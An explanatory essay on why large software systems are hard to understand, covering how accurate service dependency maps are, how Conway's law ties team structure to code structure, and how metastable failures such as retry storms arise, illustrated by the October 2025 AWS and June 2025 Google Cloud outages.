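Combining tools can reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. If an engineer accepted every connection that either Code2DFD or Attack Graph Generator reported, the map would include 373 of the 385 real connections but also more than 400 false ones. Accepting only the connections that both tools reported would remove all the false ones but leave only 279 real ones.

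Many errors came from rules of thumb that usually work. For example, the tool Prophet treats every top-level folder in a project as a service, but some folders contain something else. Deployment files are quick to read and rarely misleading, but they left out 65 components that a tool could find only by looking deeper in the code. Schneider and colleagues think better versions of these tools could get almost everything right, because existing techniques could find everything the tools missed.

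That may be true for applications like these, which are all small, written in Java and open to inspection. Meta uses 16 programming languages, and its map has hundreds of thousands of arrows. A tool would need to detect network calls in each language and read every team's settings.

Traces avoid this problem because they record actual calls, but they are often incomplete. In *Systemizing and Mitigating Topological Inconsistencies in Alibaba's Microservice Call-graph Datasets*, Huye, Liu and Sambasivan (2024) looked for missing calls in traces that Alibaba had published. Alibaba numbers each call by extending the number of the call that led to it, which makes some gaps visible. For example, a trace that contains calls 0.2 and 0.2.1.1 but not 0.2.1 is missing a call. The researchers found at least one such gap in 35% of the traces from 2021 and in 11% of those from a 12-hour period in 2022.

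Researchers can fill some of these gaps. If call 0.2 went from service A to service B, and call 0.2.1.1 went from C to D, the missing call, 0.2.1, must have gone from B to C. The researchers wrote a program, Casper, that fills gaps this way and also separates calls that services had wrongly given the same number. With Casper, the share of traces in which every recorded call was connected rose from 58% to 84% for 2021, and from 86% to 99% for 2022. But if the last call in a chain is missing, the numbers have no gap and nobody can tell, so even the 99% may include incomplete traces.

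Meta's traces also break off early, because the tracing system limits how much data it collects, some records are lost, and some services have no tracing. This happens more often deeper in the system. In traces of the service that ranks items such as posts, 80% of the call paths that reached the third level ended early, and Huye and colleagues couldn't determine what came next. Most traces of this service never got that deep, so a typical one was unaffected.

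They based their map of Meta on logs of calls between services instead, which covered every deployed service rather than just a sample of requests. They counted 393,622 arrows in these logs, although their summary of findings gives the figure as "over 180,000".

Sampling can leave a whole service off the map. Dapper originally traced one request in 1,024. At that rate, a microservice that receives nine calls in two weeks, as some of Alibaba's do, would have less than a 1% chance of appearing in even one trace during that time. Engineers could still find it in a list of running services.

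More recent research tries to work around these gaps. According to *TORAI* (2026), tools that diagnose failures from several kinds of telemetry typically assume that every service has tracing, but teams may not have time to add it everywhere. Its method is meant to find the source of a failure even when some or all traces are missing. *Trace Sampling 2.0* (2025) combines traces with a map of the code built by static analysis. Its system discards some spans to save space, then uses the map to restore the structure of the trace. When a trace contains a step that static analysis missed, the system adds it to the map.

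### Calls that happened and calls that could happen

Traces and network traffic show which calls have happened, while static analysis tries to show which could happen. During an outage, an engineer mostly wants to know what has happened in the past few minutes. An arrow for the checkout's switched-off code would be an error on a map used for this purpose. The engineer may also need to know which services share a machine, since they can slow each other down without calling each other. Winchester and colleagues found that Alibaba's machines ran an average of 15 microservice instances each.

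An auditor usually needs the map of calls that could happen. To confirm that the email service can never charge a card, the auditor has to rule out even calls that haven't happened yet. The switched-off code in the checkout matters too, because somebody could switch it back on.

A map of past calls, like a single trace, can prove that services have broken a rule but not that they never will. Uber's *CheckEnv*, for example, searches a dependency graph for calls between the production system that customers use and the staging system where engineers test changes. A static map would be better for ruling out future calls, but the tools in the Java comparison missed too many connections for an auditor to rely on them alone.

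A company can avoid this problem by blocking every call that isn't on an approved list. The auditor then doesn't have to discover every possible call, because only those on the list can go through. Monzo, a British bank, explained how it did this in *We built network isolation for 1,500 services to make Monzo more secure* (2019). Its engineers didn't want the service that handles pictures on savings pots, for example, to be able to contact a service that moves money.

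They first wrote a tool called rpcmap, which read all the bank's code in the Go programming language and looked for calls between services. It produced a file for each connection it found, and the network software used these files as its list of permitted calls. The system had over 9,300 connections, about six per service. Before the project, any service could call any of the others.

The engineers expected rpcmap to miss some connections, so they first turned on the rules in a test system without blocking anything. A call that broke the rules was either a mistake or a connection that rpcmap had missed. They fixed these cases within a couple of days, often by adding a comment to the code so that rpcmap would include the connection, and then turned on blocking in the test system. They repeated the process in the real system until no more calls broke the rules.

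When Monzo published this account, the real system was still only raising alerts. The engineers planned to wait a month before turning on blocking, in case some legitimate call was so rare that they hadn't seen it. Any map of past calls can miss a rare call, and with an ordinary map an auditor may never learn of the omission. An enforced list reveals the omission the next time the call is made, because the network blocks the call and an engineer gets an alert.

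When blocking is on, the list of services that can directly call the bank's ledger is complete, as long as the network software works. An auditor can find them by searching for files with the ledger's name. Teams that own critical services can also ask to review every new connection to them.

The list doesn't settle whether a service could reach the ledger indirectly. If each service can call six others, then within four steps a service could reach as many as

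6 + 6² + 6³ + 6⁴ = 1,554

others, which is more than the whole system. The real number would be lower, because many services call the same ones. Even so, the picture service might be able to affect the ledger through two or three permitted calls. To find out, the auditor would have to read the code of the services in between and check what they do with the requests they receive.

### Are monoliths easier to map?

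Monoliths can have tangled dependencies too. Meta still runs a large program called www, which is older than its microservices and handles most incoming requests. Other programs can make 11,359 different calls to www, while the median service at Meta offers one. On a map of services, www is a single point, so the map leaves out all the dependencies inside it. If a company merged all its services into one program, its service map would be a single point, but its system wouldn't necessarily be simpler.

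Splitting up a program doesn't guarantee a tidy structure either. Luo and colleagues found that more than 7.8% of the dependencies between microservices at Alibaba were cyclic, usually because two services called each other. An engineer can't fully understand one such service without knowing something about the other.

But engineers have better tools for mapping the inside of a monolith. In languages such as Java and Go, the compiler must match each ordinary function call to a declared function before building the program. An analysis tool can use the same information to list these calls for the exact version the company is about to release, with the line of code that makes each one. It can also follow a value, such as a card number, from one function to the next, while tools for services often lose track at the network call.

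These tools have limits too. A program can choose which function to call while it is running, for example by reading the function's name from a file. An analysis tool may then have to draw an arrow to every function the program could choose, and many of those arrows will be false. No tool can avoid such errors in every program, because no general method can determine whether a given line of code will ever run. Extra arrows are still safer for an auditor than missing ones.

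Modules in a monolith can also change each other's data through shared memory, and a map of calls leaves those changes out. A monolith usually has no equivalent of Monzo's network rules to block an unexpected call at runtime.

Companies can make services easier to map by making them less independent. Nearly all of Monzo's services were written in one language, so a single tool could find most of the connections between them. Google's Service Weaver goes further by keeping all the components in one program, where ordinary code tools can find the calls between them.

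## Who understands the whole when each team owns a part?

A map of a service system shows which services call each other, but not what each team assumes about the other teams' services. For example, the checkout team may believe that the payment service never charges a card twice, and the map does not show whether that is true. Engineers often learn such things by talking to the people who built the other service, so how a company divides its engineers into teams affects who understands what.

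### Conway's law

In 1968, the computer scientist Melvin Conway argued that the way people divide into teams affects the design of what they build. Colyer (2020) explains his reasoning in *How Do Committees Invent? and Ironies of Automation*. Someone needs a rough idea of a system's parts before the design work can be divided. Managers then give each part to a group, whose members talk to each other much more than to other groups. Parts almost never fit together by chance, so two parts will work together only if their designers have communicated and agreed on an interface. Conway concluded that organisations are "constrained to produce designs which are copies of" their own communication structures. Fred Brooks later named this Conway's law.

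Parts can also depend on each other when their designers haven't communicated. Colfer and Baldwin (2016) point out in *The mirroring hypothesis* that these hidden dependencies can make a system break down. For example, the online shop could fail to refund unshipped orders if its payment and shipping teams have never agreed on which shipping failures are final and which service starts the refund.

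Conway thought a project reached its turning point when the system became almost too complicated for its first designer to understand. The designer is then tempted to hand parts of it to other people. The designer either simplifies the system enough to understand it again or "loses control of it". If Conway is right, dividing a system among teams can be a way to carry on without understanding it.

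Many software companies now apply Conway's law in reverse, which engineers call the inverse Conway manoeuvre. They decide which services they want and then create a team for each, expecting the software to divide the same way. This goes further than Conway's claim, because it assumes that managers know the right division in advance and that software works better when it matches the teams. Conway himself advised keeping design organisations lean and flexible, because the current design is rarely the best possible one.

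### Do programs resemble the organisations that write them?

MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak (2012), in *Exploring the duality between product and organizational architectures*, compared programs that do similar jobs but come from very different organisations. Some came from open-source communities, made up mostly of volunteers who rarely meet. One of these, the accounting program GnuCash, had 138 contributors in about 27 countries. The others came from close-knit teams, mostly inside one company and at one location. If Conway was right, the parts of the volunteers' programs should depend less on each other, because volunteers have fewer chances to agree on how parts connect.

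The researchers measured this with "propagation cost", the average share of a program's files that a change to one file could affect. Suppose a program has six files. A uses B and C, B uses D, C uses E, and E uses F. A change to F could affect E, then C, then A, so it could affect four files including F itself. For changes to A, B, C, D, E and F, the numbers are 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4, which makes the propagation cost

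(1 + 2 + 2 + 3 + 3 + 4) / 6² = 15/36 ≈ 42%.

| Type of program | Open-source community | Close-knit team |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting | GnuCash, 7.7% | MyBooks, 47.1% |
| Word processor | AbiWord, 8.3% | StarWriter, 41.8% |
| Spreadsheet | Gnumeric, 23.6% | StarCalc, 54.3% |
| Operating system | Linux 2.1.32, 7.2% | Solaris, 22.6% |
| Operating system | Linux 2.6.8, 7.2% | XNU, 24.8% |
| Database | MySQL, 11.3% | Berkeley DB, 43.2% |

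In every comparison, the close-knit team's program had 2.3 to 6.1 times the propagation cost of its open-source counterpart. Gnumeric had by far the highest propagation cost of the open-source programs, so the researchers looked at who had written it. One person had made almost 40% of the changes and four people about 70%, which suggests a small team more than a community. This fits Conway's law, although the researchers looked for the explanation only after seeing the result.

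The differences are large, but the organisations may not have caused them. Volunteers may avoid any program they would have to understand as a whole before changing it, in which case only modular programs attract a community. Companies may also have cared more about speed than modularity. The comparison is between whole organisations, so we can't tell whether the boundaries between one company's teams match the boundaries in its code.

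In *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*, Nagappan, Murphy and Basili (2008) studied 3,404 binaries, the compiled files that made up Microsoft's Windows Vista operating system. For each binary, they calculated eight measures of the people who had worked on it and how they had divided the work. These included how many engineers had changed the binary and how many of them had since left Microsoft. Another measure was the lowest level of the management hierarchy at which one manager's staff had made more than 75% of the edits. A lower level meant that a smaller group effectively owned the binary.

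They used these measures to predict which binaries would be prone to failure in the six months after Vista's release. They then made the same predictions from more conventional data:

| Basis of the prediction | Share of flagged binaries that were failure-prone | Share of failure-prone binaries flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | 86% | 84% |
| Amount of change to the code | 79% | 80% |
| Complexity of the code | 79% | 66% |
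| Dependencies | 74% | 70% |
| How much of the code the tests ran | 84% | 54% |
| Bugs found before release | 74% | 63% |

Knowing who had worked on a binary helped predict its failures more than knowing how complicated it was or what it depended on. Part of this advantage may come from the number of edits, which was one of the eight measures but isn't really about organisation. Difficult code may also both need more engineers and fail more often, so Microsoft wouldn't necessarily have made a binary more reliable by letting fewer people work on it. But these binaries weren't separate network services, so how a company divides work among people seems to help predict failures even without a network between the parts.

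The broadest evidence comes from Colfer and Baldwin's review of 142 studies of the "mirroring hypothesis", the general claim that links between people match links between the parts they work on. Many of the studies concern physical products such as cars and aircraft. Of 50 studies that looked for a match in companies and industries, 70% found a strong one, 22% a partial one and 8% none. Three of the four that found none were about software.

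The match between team structure and software structure was weaker in open collaborative projects, most of them open-source software, where ten of 18 studies found no match. In some projects, the main programmers worked all over the program, and in one, people in different parts of the world changed the same module on the same day. Colfer and Baldwin think people can coordinate through the program itself because everyone can see the code, change it and test the result. This weakens a premise of Conway's argument, because programmers who can read someone else's code can sometimes connect their own code to it without talking to that person. Service teams can't do this if they can't see each other's repositories.

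Colfer and Baldwin's review only partly supports the advice to match teams to the design. Of 64 studies of how well companies performed, 21 found that matched organisations did well, but 13 found that unmatched ones did too. In ten studies, companies divided the work before they understood how the parts depended on each other, and did badly. Chrysler had a related problem with the windscreen wipers of the Jeep Cherokee. It gave a supplier written interface specifications, but the supplier misunderstood some of them, the design failed, and the companies had to start again. They succeeded the second time, with face-to-face meetings and daily phone calls.

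Companies can also change a design without first changing their teams. When open-source programmers rejected the code of Netscape's Mozilla browser as too complex, a team at Netscape redesigned it to be more modular without changing what the browser did.

### What each team knows about the others

Giving each team its own service saves effort because people mostly need to understand their own part, as Parnas intended. The payment team can know its own service thoroughly, but its knowledge of the stock service comes from documents, old conversations and memories of the last time somebody checked. That knowledge can be partial, and it can go out of date as the stock team releases new versions.

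People responsible for a whole product can be wrong about it too. MacCormack and colleagues report that the commercial managers they work with almost always think their designs are highly modular, but the neat boxes on their whiteboards "rarely reflect the actual file-to-file interactions" in the code. This problem seems to get worse when engineers do innovative work. *Why do product and organizational architectures misalign* (2017) reports that these engineers don't perceive the modules accurately and so focus on the wrong dependencies, which weakens the match between product and organisation.

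Incidents often reveal such mistakes. SNAFUcatchers' *Winter storm STELLA* reports on a March 2017 workshop where engineers from Etsy, IBM and the stock exchange IEX each presented an incident to the others and to researchers from Ohio State University.

Engineers can't see running software directly, so they interpret logs, charts and the results of commands using a mental model, their own idea of what the system contains and how it behaves. SNAFUcatchers argue that these models are always incomplete, differ from person to person and quickly go out of date. Their report opens with a rule of thumb they call Woods' theorem, which holds that as a system becomes more complex, the accuracy of any one person's model of it "decreases rapidly".

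In one incident, engineers couldn't set up a single test server because the standard version of Apache, a program that serves web pages, didn't work with a new application. They changed the automatic setup instructions to install the newest version, believing that this couldn't affect other servers. But a process that ran every ten minutes picked up the new instructions and began updating several hundred working servers, where the new version failed to start. Some monitoring tools also depended on Apache, so the engineers couldn't use them during the repair. They later learned that the site had stayed up because the update process was broken on a few servers.

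In another incident, a server became so slow that a command to list its files took minutes. Engineers examined the server and the network, then switched to a backup server, which also slowed down. Only late in the response did they consider the source of the problem, a separate program that processed logs. It had stopped accepting most messages, so they piled up on the server. An audit tool recorded every command, and each command had to wait while the tool tried to write to the blocked log. The tool therefore made the system harder to inspect during the failure.

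A common reaction in these incidents was "I didn't know that it worked this way." The engineers coped by quickly revising their mental models as they searched. There were only three incidents, the companies chose them, and nobody had tested the engineers' models beforehand. The incidents illustrate how an expert can be wrong about a system, but we can't infer from them how often this happens or whether it would happen less in a monolith.

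After an incident, companies usually hold a postmortem meeting, where engineers reconstruct what happened and correct their understanding of the system. SNAFUcatchers found that the lessons became less useful each time they crossed a boundary between departments, divisions or companies. Some companies keep a library of past postmortems, but few people read them. A team that wasn't involved in an incident may therefore keep the same misunderstanding that contributed to it.

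### Does it help to know whom to ask?

Keeping a large program in one piece doesn't guarantee that anyone understands all of it either. Windows Vista had more than 50 million lines of code. Someone reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need almost five years to finish, and the code would change long before then. Nagappan and colleagues found that an average of 31 engineers worked on each binary carried over from an earlier version of Windows. On average, only two of them had worked on the same binary for Windows Server 2003, and 14 had contributed no code to any earlier version. Vista isn't strictly a monolith, since an operating system runs many processes, but Microsoft released it as one product and still had to divide the knowledge of it among thousands of people.

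If nobody can understand the whole system, it helps to know whom to ask about each part. When each service has an owner, a checkout developer who wants to know whether it's safe to repeat a charge can ask the payment team. In a monolith that everyone edits, there may be nobody responsible for knowing the answer. A company can also assign owners to a monolith's modules, but programmers can change each other's modules more easily than each other's services, so an owner may not know about every change.

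An owner's answer can still be wrong, and the people who use the part may have better evidence. In the third incident at the STELLA workshop, a service that hundreds of teams used to build and test their code stopped responding. Its engineers came to suspect a message queue that an outside provider ran for them. The control panel showed the queue as healthy, and the provider assured them that it wasn't the problem. They moved to a new copy of the queue anyway, and the service recovered.

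Some questions also have no obvious owner, such as whether the shop refunds every order it fails to ship. A company can make someone responsible for the answer, and that person has to learn how several teams' services work. Colfer and Baldwin call it "partial mirroring" when people's knowledge extends beyond the parts they work on. Companies that assemble complex products from other firms' components often need this broader knowledge to coordinate their suppliers. In 20 studies of performance, companies with partial mirroring did well, and no study found one that did badly. But researchers often choose successful companies to study, so failures may be missing from the results.

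Ownership is less useful if the owners don't know their own code. Suppose an AI coding agent writes a service and nobody on the team reads it closely. The team can still approve changes and take responsibility for failures, but it may understand the code no better than any other team. Something similar happens when everyone who wrote a service leaves the company. Nagappan and colleagues counted the engineers who had left because whoever takes over their code may not know the reasons for a design or a bug fix.

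Unlike a departed engineer, an agent can reread the code whenever someone has a question, and it can read several teams' code at once. But in the WideSWE experiments, seeing all the repositories at once helped agents only a little when they made changes. An agent also can't look up a reason that nobody recorded, and people who have never read the code will find it hard to tell whether the agent's explanation is right.

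## How do sound components combine into failures nobody predicted?

Even if every team understood its own service perfectly, the services could still fail together unexpectedly. The best-studied failures of this kind are metastable failures, in which a brief disturbance pushes a system into a bad state that outlasts the disturbance. They can happen without any broken hardware, software bug or mistaken setting. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021), in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, introduced the idea to explain outages from years of running large systems, and wrote that such failures are much easier to explain in hindsight than to predict.

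### Stable, vulnerable and failed systems

Bronson and colleagues describe three states a system can be in. A stable system has so little load that it recovers from any temporary overload. A vulnerable system handles its normal load, but a trigger, such as a surge in traffic, a power cut or a faulty update, can push it into the failed state. A failed system gets very little useful work done, because a feedback loop keeps it overloaded even after the trigger has gone. Bronson and colleagues consider this loop the root cause, because many different triggers can start it and fixing one trigger leaves the others.

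*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes a database that can answer 300 requests a second. If engineers add a cache that answers 90% of requests, the system can serve 3,000 a second, because only 300 of them reach the database. But if the cache then fails, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can handle. The engineers could avoid this risk by never serving more than 300 requests a second, but then they would gain little from the cache. Companies run vulnerable systems all the time because it is much more efficient.

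### A retry storm, step by step

The most familiar metastable failure is the retry storm, in which retries of failed calls keep a system overloaded. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu et al., 2026) models one with two components. A server handles up to 35 messages per time step, in the order they arrive. A retrier, which represents all the server's clients, sends it 30 new requests per step and resends each unanswered request every 4 steps until it gets an answer.

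The server can handle 5 more messages per step than it normally receives. Each overdue request adds one message every 4 steps, so the number of overdue requests that would fill this spare capacity is roughly

(35 − 30) × 4 = 20.

Suppose a surge doubles the new requests to 60 per step, so the queue grows by 25 per step. If the surge lasts 3 steps, it leaves 75 messages in the queue, about two steps' work. No request waits long enough for the retrier to send it again. The server then uses its spare capacity to clear the queue in 15 steps.

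Now suppose the surge lasts 10 steps. After 6 steps, the queue holds 150 messages, more than the server can handle in 4 steps, so the retrier starts to resend requests that are still in the queue. When the surge ends, only 30 new requests arrive per step, but each waits more than 4 steps, so the retrier sends it at least twice. The server therefore receives at least 60 messages per step and can handle only 35. The queue keeps growing, and once the wait passes 8 steps, the retrier sends each request at least three times, so the server runs at full capacity but mostly answers requests it has already answered.

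Someone reading either component's code would find nothing obviously wrong. The server works through its queue as fast as it can, and retrying is the standard remedy for lost messages. Unique keys like Stripe's would stop the retries from charging a card twice, but the server would still spend time on them.

Retries multiply when several layers of a system make them. Suppose the customer's app calls a gateway, the gateway calls the checkout, the checkout calls the payment service, and the payment service calls a database. Each of the four callers makes up to three attempts. If the database is overloaded and every attempt fails, a single press of "buy" can send it

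3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81

requests. Three attempts is a modest limit, and each team can find it in its own code, but the number 81 doesn't appear in anyone's code.

Huang and colleagues proved that a system will always recover from a temporary overload if its normal load is below its capacity divided by the largest factor by which feedback, such as retries, can multiply the work. If one layer makes up to three attempts per request, that limit is a third of capacity. If four layers each make up to three attempts, the work can multiply 81 times, so a database that can answer 300 requests a second is guaranteed to recover only if its normal load is below about 4 a second. A busier database may still recover, depending on what triggered the overload. If retries are unlimited, no load is low enough to guarantee recovery.

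Teams have a good reason to add retries anyway. Brooker (2021), an engineer at AWS, notes in *Metastability and Distributed Systems* that retries hide small faults and so reduce the error rate a team sees from day to day. They can also turn a short outage into a retry storm, but the team may not find that out for years. Brooker worries that teams who regularly review metrics such as error rates and act on them may be making their systems more fragile.

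### Metastable failures in practice

Huang and colleagues searched for metastable failures in hundreds of public incident reports from cloud providers and smaller companies. Most of the cases they found were older than the term, so they looked for signs of such failures: a temporary trigger, extra work that kept the system overloaded after the trigger had gone, and typical repairs such as turning away some traffic.

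"Metastable Failures in the Wild" studies 22 failures at 11 organisations that continued after their original trigger was gone. It draws 21 of them from public incident reports and one from Twitter, where two of its authors worked. At least 4 of 15 major AWS outages in a decade were metastable, including the one in December 2021, when engineers lost their live monitoring. In more than half of the 22 cases, retried requests kept the failure going. The outages commonly lasted 4 to 10 hours, and one at IBM lasted more than three days.

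These counts are rough. Many reports gave few details, so the researchers relied on judgment and marked some cases as only plausible. Their search suggests that metastable failures are a small share of published incidents but a substantial share of the worst ones.

Huang and colleagues also produced metastable failures deliberately. In one experiment, a database ran on three machines, and a client sent it a steady stream of requests. The client waited 3 seconds for each answer and retried up to four times. The researchers then took away most of the main machine's processor time for a few seconds:

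| Processor time removed | Length of slowdown | Normal requests per second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | Did not recover |
| 80% | 9 seconds | 6,200 | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 4,200 | Recovered |

In the run that failed, the client's attempts rose to about 20,000 a second, while successful requests fell to about 600 a second. The database still hadn't recovered when the experiment ended several minutes later. The slowdown lasted only one second longer than in the run that recovered, so an engineer who tested the system with the 9-second fault could easily have concluded that it was safe.

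### Where is the fault?

Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that the fault behind a metastable failure lies in how the components affect each other, and that each component can be sound on its own. To make this precise, they give each component a "potential", a number that measures how far it is from a good state. The potential is zero in a good state, and the component's own actions never increase it. If the server's queue holds Q messages and the retrier has P unanswered requests, their potentials are

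max(0, Q − 35) for the server, and max(0, P − 20) for the retrier.

A component is "stabilizing" if its potential falls to zero and stays there for as long as its surroundings behave well. The server stabilizes if it receives fewer than 35 messages per step, and the retrier stabilizes if it receives more useful answers than new requests.

Each condition depends on the other component. After a long surge, the retrier sends too many messages because the answers are late, and the answers are late because the server receives too many messages. Each component would keep its contract if the other did. *Metastability as a failed conditional discharge of rely-guarantee composition*, a blog post, makes the same diagnosis using TLA+, a language for specifying systems. In that model, the shock pushes the two components outside the conditions their contracts assume.

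Farahbakhsh and colleagues define a "metastable fault" as a loop of components in which each one can increase the next one's potential or stop it from falling. They prove that a metastable failure requires such a loop, provided that the components are stabilizing and that each can settle once the components affecting it have settled. Without a loop, at least one component has no neighbour that can destabilize it, so it settles. It then counts as part of the well-behaved surroundings of the remaining components, so at least one of those settles too, and so on until every component has settled. A system that never settles even though its surroundings behave well must therefore contain a loop.

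A loop doesn't always cause a failure, because the outcome also depends on the order of events. The remedies therefore mostly change the timing. For example, the server could keep retries in a separate queue and handle new requests first. It can handle all 30 new requests in each step, so they would get answers before the retrier resent them, and the spare capacity would gradually clear the backlog. Each message would need a flag showing whether it is a retry.

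Farahbakhsh and colleagues also recommend exponential backoff, in which the retrier waits longer after each failed attempt. This works if the retrier lengthens the wait for every request. But if each new request starts with its own 4-step timer, the retrier still sends each one at least twice while the queue is long. That makes 60 messages per step, which is too many.

Some loops are much harder to spot. A large gaming platform used a manager program to keep a minimum number of servers active. Each server regularly sent it a "heartbeat", a short message to show that it was working. If the heartbeats stopped, the manager put that server to sleep and woke another. When several servers crashed, the rest became so overloaded that they missed their heartbeats. The manager put them to sleep at once, but their replacements took longer to wake. When the replacements started, there were too few of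 them, so they also became overloaded and missed their heartbeats. The number of active servers kept rising and falling even after the crashed ones had recovered.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues designed a manager that delays putting servers to sleep until the replacements are awake, and proved that it would always recover. Their proof covers a simplified model of the platform, not the software the company runs.

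They also describe a loop from earlier research that involved heat. After an air conditioner failed, a server's processor overheated, and a program that controls temperature put the server to sleep. The program that assigns work treated the sleeping server as idle and sent it more work, which kept it hot. A dependency graph wouldn't include this loop because it records calls between services and not the effects of heat.

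Farahbakhsh and colleagues say engineers can find metastable faults by checking pairs of components, without analysing the whole system at once. This would make the problem much more manageable, but they would first need a list of every way one component can affect another. The paper acknowledges that designers rarely model temperature, and that the gaming platform's fault was hard to find without a postmortem.

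### Can engineers predict the next one?

Bronson and colleagues challenged researchers to predict metastable failures rather than explain them afterward. In 2025, two groups proposed ways to do this.

*Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of tools for use at AWS. The fastest is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. Here a state is the number of requests in the queue and the number waiting for a retry. The model takes seconds to estimate whether a system in a given state will tend to recover or get worse, so engineers can try thousands of settings. They check the most worrying settings in a simulator, which takes minutes, and then with a dummy service on real machines, which takes hours. Finally, they stress-test the real service.

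Their main example is a single server that can handle 10 requests a second and normally receives 5. Its clients wait 5 seconds for an answer and retry up to five times. In a simulation, the load rose to 15 requests a second for ten minutes and then returned to 5. When the queue had room for 150 requests, the server failed to recover in the remaining half hour, although the normal load was only half its capacity. The server did recover when the queue had room for 35.

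A request at the back of a full 150-place queue waits 15 seconds, so the client times out and sends it again. With 35 places, the longest wait is about 3.5 seconds, and the client is still waiting when the answer arrives. The server rejects more requests during the surge, but its work on the ones it accepts isn't wasted. An engineer might have assumed that a longer queue was safer.

*Modeling Metastability* (Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues, 2025) uses a model with no probabilities, in which work is represented as tokens that move between queues in rounds. To test whether a state is metastable, the paper compares two copies of the system that receive the same input, one starting in that state and the other starting empty. If some input makes their outputs differ forever, the disturbance that led to the state has had a permanent effect.

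In one example, a server handles three requests per round, and clients resend up to three requests per round when more than four are waiting. After a burst of ten requests, the server handles three each round and clients resend three, so the queue never empties, even if no new requests arrive.

In this model, a program can find every metastable state by checking all the states the system can reach. That is practical only for small systems. A system with three queues of up to 150 tokens each has as many as 151³ ≈ 3.4 million states, and the method compares them in pairs.

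The token model gives definite answers and includes failures that don't look like overload, such as endless oscillation, but the paper calls it a simple sketch and doesn't test its predictions against a real system. Isaacs and colleagues compare their simpler models with more realistic ones, which revealed an error. After the surge, retries made up a 20% larger share of requests in the dummy service than in the simulator, and the researchers didn't yet know why.

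The Markov chain also ignores how long each request has been waiting. Farahbakhsh and colleagues (2026) object that this history matters in a metastable failure because it determines when retries happen. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) further develops the theory behind the AWS tools.

Isaacs and colleagues had simulated at most three services that depend on each other. They say that simulating more would only take more engineering work, and that fairly simple models were enough for a range of failures at AWS. They wanted to eventually rule out metastable failures in every service AWS manages, and called their tools first steps towards this. Five months after they presented this work, AWS had a major outage that included a metastable failure.

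### The AWS outage of October 2025

The outage began in AWS's Northern Virginia region at 11:48 p.m. on 19 October 2025 and lasted more than 14 hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to the software that manages network addresses for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on.

AWS had divided this software into two components to make it more reliable. The Planner regularly writes a plan that lists which machines should receive DynamoDB's traffic. The Enactor carries out the plan by updating DNS, the system that programs use to look up network addresses. Three copies of the Enactor run independently, so that the others can continue if one fails. That night, two of them interfered with each other:

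1. The first Enactor picked up a plan, checked that it was newer than the last one applied, and began updating addresses. It ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner wrote many newer plans in the meantime, and the second Enactor quickly applied one of them to every address.
3. The first Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main address for the region and replaced the newer plan with its old one. Its check was by then out of date.
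4. The second Enactor deleted plans that were much older than the one it had just applied, including the old plan that was now in use.

This removed every network address for DynamoDB in the region. It also left the records in an inconsistent state that stopped all the Enactors from applying new plans, so engineers had to fix the problem by hand. Each Enactor would have worked correctly by itself, but AWS describes their interaction as a defect, so the design was flawed.

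Customers experienced three overlapping periods of trouble:

| Problem for customers | Period | Immediate cause |
|---|---|---|
| Programs couldn't connect to DynamoDB | 11:48 p.m. to 2:40 a.m. | Missing network addresses |
| New virtual machines failed to start or had connection problems | 2:25 a.m. to 1:50 p.m. | Overload, then a backlog of network settings |
| Connections through some load balancers failed | 5:30 a.m. to 2:09 p.m. | Failed health checks on working machines |

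Engineers restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., but a subsystem called the DropletWorkflow Manager stayed broken. It tracks the physical servers that run customers' virtual machines and holds a lease on each one. To keep a lease, it has to check the server every few minutes, and that check requires DynamoDB. So leases had been expiring throughout the database outage, and AWS can't start a new virtual machine on a server without a lease.

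When DynamoDB came back, the manager tried to renew the leases, but there were so many that the attempts timed out. Each failed attempt added more work to the queue, and the manager made no progress even though the outage that triggered the problem was over. AWS says the manager had entered "congestive collapse", a term Isaacs and colleagues use to define a metastable failure.

AWS had no established procedure for this situation. After trying several other fixes, its engineers limited incoming work at 4:14 a.m. and restarted some of the manager's machines, which cleared their queues. By 5:28 a.m., three hours after DynamoDB recovered, the manager had a lease on every server.

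By then, another subsystem had a large backlog of network settings to deliver, so many new virtual machines started without a working connection. The health checker in the load balancers, which share traffic among machines, tested new machines before their settings arrived, failed them, and then passed them on a later test. Machines kept going in and out of service, and the extra work slowed the health checker, which set off an automatic safety measure that took still more working machines out of service. Engineers ended the connection errors at 9:36 a.m. by switching that safety measure off.

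AWS's support site failed in a similar way. It moved to another region as designed, and it could bypass a subsystem that held account information if that subsystem failed to respond. But the subsystem responded with invalid data, so the site locked out legitimate customers.

After the outage, AWS switched off the Planner and Enactor worldwide until it could fix them. It also planned to limit how much capacity failed health checks can remove, and to add tests of how the lease manager recovers to its existing tests at large scale.

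### Google Cloud's restart surge

Recovery also caused an overload at Google Cloud on 12 June 2025. Google blamed a bug in Service Control, a program that checks customers' usage limits (quoted in Willison, 2025). Google had released the faulty code region by region, but nothing had triggered it. Then someone added a policy with blank fields, and Google's database copied the policy worldwide within seconds. Service Control crashed in every region and kept crashing each time it restarted.

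Engineers finished disabling the faulty code within 40 minutes. But so many copies of Service Control then restarted in the larger regions that they overloaded the database they depended on, according to the copy of the report on Ventrata's status page. BTW Media's *One policy every region* explains that the program lacked randomized backoff, which would have spread out the restarts. Google's public status page also relied on the affected systems, which delayed the first notice to customers by about an hour.

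### Would a monolith avoid these failures?

A monolith can have metastable failures too. Garbage collection, the process that frees memory a program no longer needs, caused one at Twitter. Huang and colleagues describe a stress test of a core service on a busy day. As the queue grew, the service had to keep more data in memory, so garbage collection took more processor time. This slowed requests, so the queue grew further. Operators reduced the load to more than 20% below its level before the peak, but the success rate kept falling. It returned to an acceptable level only after they restarted the service.

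The researchers then reproduced this loop inside a single Java program, with no other services. Each job used about a megabyte of memory. After a surge of jobs, the program stayed slow even when jobs arrived less often. More memory made the program less vulnerable but didn't remove the problem.

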